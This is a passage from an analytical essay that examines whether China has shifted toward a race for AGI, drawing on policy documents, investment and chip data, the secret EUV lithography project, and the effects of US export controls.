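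American officials kept talking about a race even as they held talks with China. In the same interview, Bessent said that American laboratories had to stay ahead because this was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Trump said in Shenzhen that he opposed any "globalist regulation" of superintelligence, which is hard to reconcile with China's wish to work through the United Nations. The dispute over chips also remained unresolved, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

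The governments set the next round of talks for 27 November. Three days before the talks, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri proposed in Caixin that the two sides discuss what developers must do before releasing a system, which is close to Bessent's wish to compare tests. This would require more of both countries than the incident channel does. Washington and Moscow kept a hotline open through most of the Cold War, and it did not slow their arms race. A developer that must finish a set of tests before releasing a model may lose weeks to a foreign competitor, so a government that imposed such tests and let its rival see the results would give that rival some evidence of restraint.

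## Whether China has changed course

If China were racing for decisive advantage, its leaders would probably name AGI or superintelligence as a national goal and concentrate their scarce chips in a few enormous computing centres. They would also spend very large sums of state money on training the most advanced models, keep the work secret, and restrict the researchers doing it. Any one of these signs alone could have another explanation. The essays also cannot have caused anything China was already doing before June 2024.

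Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* that China is not in such a race. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes a passage in which he finds it plausible that AI could one day let the leading country keep its advantage indefinitely, but he argues that the Chinese government isn't acting on that theory. As evidence, he and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, write in The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025) that they found no sign of a major investment in a Manhattan-style project and that most of China's influential policy advisers do not expect AGI soon.

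The Jamestown Foundation reached nearly the opposite conclusion two weeks later, describing AGI as "written into China’s operating system for modernization". Both wrote soon after the State Council released the AI+ Initiative.

### AGI as a state goal

China's top leaders first used the term 通用人工智能 in the spring of 2023, more than a year before *Situational Awareness*. At a meeting, the Politburo called for its development and for an "innovation ecosystem" around it. In ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, an article from early 2025, a Believer and a Skeptic debate what the leaders meant. The Believer points out that ChatGPT had appeared a few months earlier and that everyone was talking about human-level AI. The Skeptic cites a *People's Daily* article, published a couple of months after the meeting, that explained the term as AI that can do many tasks, in contrast to specialised AI,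 and said it was still in its "early stages".

The Skeptic has the better evidence, because the Party often uses such articles to explain its announcements. The ministries' response also supports the Skeptic's view. The industry ministry included AGI in a funding round alongside the metaverse, humanoid robots and brain-computer interfaces. Beijing, Anhui and Guangdong announced AGI initiatives, but their details mostly concerned healthcare, government services, city management and self-driving cars.

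The Chinese government's language on AI has changed little since June 2024. Personal Learnings, a site that reproduces the newsletter High Capacity, notes that Xi did not mention AGI at the Politburo's 2025 study session on AI. Transformer found no mention of AGI in the August 2025 document on the AI+ Initiative, and says the initiative's most urgent aims are to boost the economy and deal with demographic problems. According to ChinaTalk, the initiative was already in the government's annual work report for 2024, which came out three months before Aschenbrenner's essays.

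In the 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, the Chinese government promises to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Transformer reads this as a sign that the government has not committed to any approach. The plan also covers AI agents and robots, and Business Standard's *Beyond AI* lists quantum technology, nuclear fusion, 6G and biomanufacturing among the plan's other priorities. The previous plan named "next-generation AI" as one of seven frontier technologies, so the explicit mention of AGI looks like a small step up. But this promise has no deadline, unlike the 2017 plan.

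Jamestown bases its argument on the AI+ Initiative, not on how often officials mention AGI. The initiative ties frontier models to industrial upgrading, with milestones in 2027, 2030 and 2035. Jamestown thinks Chinese planners expect the pursuit of AGI and the spread of AI through the economy to reinforce each other. This is a fair challenge to anyone who treats a focus on factories as proof that China has no interest in AGI, since factories can supply the revenue and data that AI research needs.

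Chinese leaders keep giving ordinary applications of AI high priority, whereas a government that expected the first superintelligence to decide the whole competition would treat them as secondary. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) describes officials as intent on widespread domestic use that they can monitor and steer. Their desire for control has sometimes slowed AI down. Baidu demonstrated its chatbot Ernie in March 2023, but had to wait months for regulators to finish their rules and grant a licence before releasing it to the public. The delay is weak evidence about whether China is racing, though, because a government can hold back a public chatbot while its laboratories work as fast as they can.

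The Party and the cabinet issued guidelines on 9 October 2026 that give more recent evidence. Reuters' *China vows to curb tech bubbles, keep AI risks in check* reports that they promised breakthroughs in AI theory, more computing power, and use of the "new nationwide system", a state-led way of organising large projects, to speed up landmark products. Jamestown had cited a "new national system" as evidence that the state, laboratories and companies were mobilising together. But in the same guidelines, the Party and the cabinet warned against bubbles and blind investment and threatened to hold officials accountable for major losses, which gives those officials good reason not to gamble on superintelligence.

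On 16 November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, published a warning that in an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). Like Zheng Nanning in 2025, the journal treated the intelligence explosion, one of Aschenbrenner's main premises, as a danger. Some Chinese readers take the phrase more loosely, to mean a "burst" of intelligence.

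### Computing power

China's early state spending on AI went to many small projects. ChinaTalk's Skeptic says that after the 2017 plan, the government spent only about $300 million on an AI "megaproject", which ended up funding dozens of small ones. When the industry ministry later called for AGI projects, it described ones that aimed to have data centres with just 1,024 advanced chips by 2025. By then, American companies were building clusters of 100,000.

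The Believer blames American export controls for China's lack of very large AI clusters and says that China would build them if it had the chips. The Skeptic answers that China added an estimated one million AI chips in 2024 alone, enough in theory for several such clusters, but scattered them among small data centres that often stood partly idle. The Skeptic thinks China lacks someone who believes in AGI strongly enough to bring the chips together. However, the chip count overstates China's computing power, because its domestic chips are weaker and harder to use than Nvidia's.

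In 2026, Transformer still found no concerted move by the government to centralise computing. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), a collection of observations from the July conference in Shanghai, reports that Chinese companies still train their most advanced models largely on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which they use through partners abroad. A state racing for dominance would hardly want its best models to depend on machines in other countries, where Washington might cut off access, but it might have no alternative until it had enough chips of its own.

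Paul Triolo, one of the contributors, describes two developments that could lead to more centralisation. The government is likely to work with the chipmaker SMIC, Huawei and other chip designers to decide who gets SMIC's most advanced production. Huawei has also displayed a system that links up to 8,192 of its chips to work as a single computer. Triolo expects its first users to come more from state-backed cloud companies, telecom operators and state-owned firms than from the independent laboratories that build China's best models. A government decision to send most of these systems to one laboratory would be a much clearer sign of a race.

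Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke point to a change in the other direction, an April 2025 law that promised private businesses stronger rights. The law came out of a reform resolution that Xi and other leaders drafted in 2024. The Wire China presents this change as a possible loosening of state control, though it was too early to tell. A government preparing to merge its AI companies into a national project would probably not start by promising them more independence.

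### The money

Comparing investment is difficult because China relies more on state finance and the United States more on private capital. The Chinese and American figures also often cover different years. The rows below use the most comparable published figures.

| Type of spending | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| A large company's capital spending, per year | Alibaba: $17.5 billion (three-year plan from 2025) | Amazon: $77.8 billion; Microsoft: $75.6 billion; Google: $52.6 billion (all 2024) |
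| A large AI investment programme, per year | Bank of China: $28 billion | Stargate: $100 billion (intended) |
| Money for one AI developer | Zhipu: about $2 billion raised in total | OpenAI: $13 billion from Microsoft alone |
| Investment in AI companies | State-guided funds: over $184 billion (2000–2023) | Private funding: $285 billion (2025 alone) |

The figures for company spending and the investment programmes come from ChinaTalk, and those for Zhipu and OpenAI come from Transformer. The last row comes from the Greek news site Enikos, which summarises a report in the New York Times.

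In January 2025 the Bank of China promised the AI industry 1 trillion yuan, about $140 billion, over five years, through equity, loans, bonds, insurance and leasing. Its chairman, Ge Haijiao, called large AI models a strategic pillar of national security. The Believer sees this as clear evidence of commitment. The Skeptic replies that the money has to support the whole industry, including robots, drones, new materials and biomanufacturing, as well as AGI research. Stargate, a planned network of data centres for OpenAI, concentrates on computing power for advanced AI. The Skeptic also doubts that cautious state bankers would bet on an unproven path to AGI. However, Ge named computing centres in eight designated hubs as a priority, so a large part of the money may go to computing.

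Dollar totals may understate what China can do. DeepSeek built strong models with less computing power than its American rivals. Local governments may also give a programme cheap electricity or free computing. Enikos reports that the Beijing authorities offer companies at one technology park free computing worth tens of millions of dollars.

The growth of Chinese spending is a better test of whether China has changed course than the gap with the United States, because a poorer country could be racing as hard as it could and still spend less. Alibaba's plan was larger than its total capital spending over the previous decade, and the government and state banks pledged hundreds of billions of dollars more during 2025. These increases came after the essays, so the change is real. But Alibaba rents out computing power, and a boom in ordinary AI services would justify building more of it even without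 a race.

### Companies that want AGI

Chinese company founders talk about AGI far more boldly than their government does. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek has said, "Our destination is AGI." Yang Zhilin of Moonshot AI called AGI the only thing worth doing in the next ten years, and Tang Jie of Zhipu has described research on "superintelligence" and how to control it. Amadori and colleagues list Alibaba among the companies aiming explicitly for superintelligence, though they cite a news headline that gives AGI, not superintelligence, as the company's primary objective.

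Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, gave a commercial reason for building AI that can do most human work. Wages make up about half of the world's economic output, so such an AI would create the world's largest industry. The ambition is huge, but other companies could share in the industry and no government would have to fall.

People also mean different things by AGI. Qian, in *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki*, mentions a new "AGI Bar" in Shanghai that makes fun of the hype, and advises anyone asking whether China takes AGI seriously to first say what they mean by AGI and whom they mean by China. Alvin Wang Graylin found that Chinese laboratories generally use the term for AI "smart enough to do human work" and see it as one long-term goal among several. Jacques Thibodeau, who wrote the LessWrong post about *Qiushi*, thinks Chinese companies have begun to believe in AGI but not in superintelligence.

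If they are right, Chinese companies share only half of the race narrative. These companies could still adopt the other half, because some have begun to discuss AI that improves itself. Thibodeau reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls self-improvement "a very plain idea".

For now, many Chinese AI developers are thinking about catching up. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) describes AGI-Next, a public summit that Zhipu and Tsinghua University held in Beijing in January 2026. Tang said at the summit that the gap between Chinese and American models might not have narrowed, and proposed judging models by how much intelligence they gain from each unit of resources. Yao Shunyu of Tencent was more optimistic. Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models* reports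 that he expects Chinese teams to catch up fast once others have shown that a technical path works. Following a proven path would be a good strategy in ordinary competition, but it would be hopeless if the first country to develop AGI could stop everyone else.

The companies are also unwilling to slow down because they are behind. Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026) reports that researchers at leading Chinese laboratories thought they trailed the Americans by months or more, and that some considered existential risk a distant concern. These views could keep the race going even if the state has no plan for dominance.

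The government has moved closer to at least one of these companies. Soon after DeepSeek's success in January 2025, Liang met Premier Li Qiang and Xi. The Skeptic points out that hardware companies such as Huawei and BYD got the best seats at the meeting with Xi. Li seems to have offered Liang only some lines about AI applications in the annual work report. But by July 2026, according to Graylin, DeepSeek was partly state-owned, and its valuation rested partly on expected state support. Central and local governments were also seeking shares in other AI start-ups, some of which resisted because state ownership could hurt them abroad.

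### Secrecy, and what outsiders might miss

Leading Chinese developers still release many of their models as open weights, which anyone can download and modify. A state that expected its best model to win a struggle for survival would presumably end such releases. In 2026 the heads of several laboratories said the government had not pressed them to stop.

China may be changing course. Reuters and the Financial Times reported in July 2026 that Chinese authorities were considering tighter export controls on advanced AI models, after meeting with large companies about restricting foreign access to the most capable ones. Graylin and colleagues suggest three ways to reconcile these reports with what the laboratories said: the laboratories may not have been told, officials may disagree among themselves, or the proposed restrictions may be narrower than a general ban on open weights. A broad ban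 would be one of the most important changes so far.

The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI founders and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. This resembles how a government treats weapons scientists, but governments also protect valuable commercial technology, and Beijing may have feared that the founders and researchers would be arrested, recruited or questioned about trade secrets.

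The absence of an obvious programme is weaker evidence if outsiders are looking for the wrong thing. In a report on Wuhan, CSET describes a plan to reach AGI by combining large models with AI agents that learn from acting in natural environments. Beijing scientists proposed this approach in 2021, and it is now being tested in Wuhan, with plans to extend it nationwide. CSET says the trial had attracted no attention outside China. Analysts who count chips in giant data centres could overlook a programme like that, although this one was proposed three years before the essays.

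An American-style programme would be harder to hide because it would need enormous amounts of electricity and hardware. But China has kept other large technical projects secret for years.

### The secret chip programme

The most advanced chips require machines that print tiny circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells them, and it has never sold one to a customer in China. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (December 2025) reported that a team in Shenzhen had built a working prototype of one.

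The work was secret. Former ASML engineers received identity cards with false names and had to use them inside the laboratory. Huawei coordinated companies and state institutes across the country, and the effort involved thousands of engineers. Some Huawei employees slept at their workplaces during the week, and teams on the most sensitive tasks had restricted phone access. According to state media, the wider semiconductor strategy was overseen by Ding Xuexiang, the vice-premier who had spoken in Davos about the need for brakes.

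The prototype could produce the right light by early 2025 but had not yet made a working chip. The government wanted working chips by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. In mid-2026, Graylin's contacts estimated that a usable Chinese machine was about five years away.

Reuters' sources called the project China's version of the Manhattan Project. It shared the original's secrecy and government backing, and some of its urgency. One source said it aimed to make advanced chips entirely on Chinese machines and remove the United States from China's supply chains. Such chips could be used in a race for superintelligence, but also in smartphones, weapons and ordinary AI services.

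The dates rule out most of the possible causes of the project:

- **2014:** China sets up its first large state fund for semiconductors.
- **2018:** Washington begins pressing the Netherlands to block sales of the machines to China, and imposes sanctions on the Chinese telecom company ZTE. Within weeks of the ZTE sanctions, Xi tells scientists that core technologies cannot be "obtained, bought, or begged for".
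- **2019:** China starts an aggressive campaign to recruit chip experts working abroad, and Washington puts Huawei on a trade blacklist.
- **October 2022:** The Biden administration greatly widens the export controls.
- **November 2022:** OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- **June 2024:** Aschenbrenner publishes *Situational Awareness*.
- **Early 2025:** The team completes the prototype, around the time of DeepSeek's success.

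Reuters calls the prototype the result of a six-year government effort, so the effort began around 2019. It cannot have been a response to ChatGPT, DeepSeek or the essays. The 2022 controls came three years too late to start it, though they may have brought it more money and urgency. The restrictions of 2018 and 2019 are a much better explanation, and Xi gave the same reason in his remark to the scientists.

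China wanted its own chip industry before 2018, as the state fund shows. But it would have had much less reason to spend years secretly copying an ASML machine from salvaged parts if it could have bought one. American pressure therefore probably explains the project's form and urgency better than it explains the underlying ambition. The belief that superintelligence would decide which political system survives explains very little of the project, because that belief became influential in Washington years later.

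China also kept the project secret for about six years, which should reduce confidence that no secret AGI programme exists. But a prototype that fills nearly one factory floor is much easier to hide than a chain of data centres that draws as much power as a city.

### Comparing the possible causes

The chip project began too early for the AI breakthroughs to have caused it. Other changes came later, and Chinese officials, investors or researchers have said what changed their minds in some cases.

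ChatGPT is the most likely reason the Politburo began to mention AGI. The leaders used the term within months of ChatGPT's release, after years of Chinese AI policy focused on facial recognition, surveillance, self-driving cars and automation. Even the Skeptic accepts that ChatGPT was probably on their minds, and argues that they therefore meant language models rather than superintelligence.

DeepSeek's success is the clearest cause of the excitement in 2025. Allen Zhu, a prominent venture capitalist who had dismissed believers in AGI as "delusional" a year earlier, said in February 2025 that "DeepSeek is almost making me believe in AGI." That month Gao Wen, who had called AGI a distant possibility the previous July, wrote in *People's Daily* that the world was moving from weak AI to strong AI, and called AI a "strategic commanding height in great power competition". That description comes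 close to the race narrative, but it may reflect confidence in Chinese technology as much as fear of America's.

DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, and the Bank of China announced its plan the same month with officials from several ministries present. A plan on that scale must have been in preparation earlier, so R1 did not prompt it. The Wire China argues that the government pushed AI+ harder after two good Chinese models of 2024, GLM-4 and DeepSeek's V3. On this account, success at home encouraged Beijing to spread AI through the economy, which is nearly the opposite of panic about an American lead.

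Later American models gave Chinese companies a target to match. The researchers in Mint's report compare their models with American ones and want to close the gap. New models may also explain some of the growing official concern about safety. But Chinese regulators had already warned in 2025 of sudden leaps in intelligence that might lead AI to compete with people for control, so the warning in *Qiushi* had domestic precedents.

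The essays have the weakest direct link to any of these changes. They certainly could have reached Chinese policy experts. A month before *Situational Awareness* appeared, Bit Wise (2024), an anonymous contributor to ChinaTalk, reported that Chinese outlets quickly translated what prominent Western figures said about AI. But the experts were already discussing the gap with the United States at a panel in Beijing that spring. None of the Chinese officials, founders and investors quoted by ChinaTalk or by Graylin and colleagues gives an American essay as the reason for a decision. An official might not admit to the influence, and an idea can spread without anyone remembering where it came from. Still, Zhu named DeepSeek, and the people Graylin met complained about export controls and blacklists.

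### Why the chip controls are different

The essays may have had little direct influence, but the race narrative could still have affected China by helping to justify the controls. This is much harder to test. A Chinese planner's complaints about a chip shortage are good evidence that the controls mattered to China, but they don't show why Washington adopted them, because the planner would complain in the same way if American officials had cared only about missiles.

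Timing is also weaker evidence here than it is for ChatGPT or DeepSeek, which appeared on particular days, because the controls came in stages. Worry in Washington about AGI influenced the later tightening more than the original rules. If China spent more on domestic chips in 2024, the increase might be partly a response to the original controls, partly a response to the tightening, and partly the result of a plan that dated from 2018. Only the part of the tightening that would not have happened without the narrative could be attributed to the narrative.

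The controls also give China's leaders a reason to distrust the United States and build their own chips, but deprive them of the hardware they would need for a race now. If observers see no giant Chinese training cluster, they can't easily tell whether Beijing doesn't want one or can't build one. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI told Transformer that betting everything on computing power wouldn't make sense for Chinese laboratories, because they are short of chips and money. She thinks spreading AI through industry suits China's strengths better. If she is right, the controls may have pushed China away from a race for superintelligence in the short run, even as they drove it to build the chip industry that such a race would need.

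Graylin and colleagues write that the controls still hinder Chinese companies, since Huawei's chips are about two generations behind the best foreign ones and engineers lose time adapting models to them. Supporters can reasonably say that this was the purpose of the controls. But Chinese companies have learned to train models abroad and get more out of weaker chips, and Graylin thinks further tightening would now achieve less. *The Real Stakes of the AI Race*, published in Foreign Affairs, describes a "snowball effect" in which American restrictions and Chinese responses make each other more aggressive. It warns that a cornered China will look for leverage over the United States, possibly in the Taiwan Strait.

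The Trump administration's decision to sell China better chips is a partial test of whether the controls alone were driving China's search for self-reliance. If they were, looser controls should have weakened it. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 still called for breakthroughs across the whole chain of chip production, and the guidelines of October again promised more computing power. This suggests that China wants its own chips whatever the United States does. But Chinese leaders know that a later president could stop the sales again, so they may still be responding to the controls.

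The Chinese government's intentions would be easier to judge if Chinese chips became plentiful, perhaps around 2030. If the government still left the chips spread among cloud companies, factories and competing laboratories, a shortage could no longer explain why it had not built an enormous cluster for one national project.
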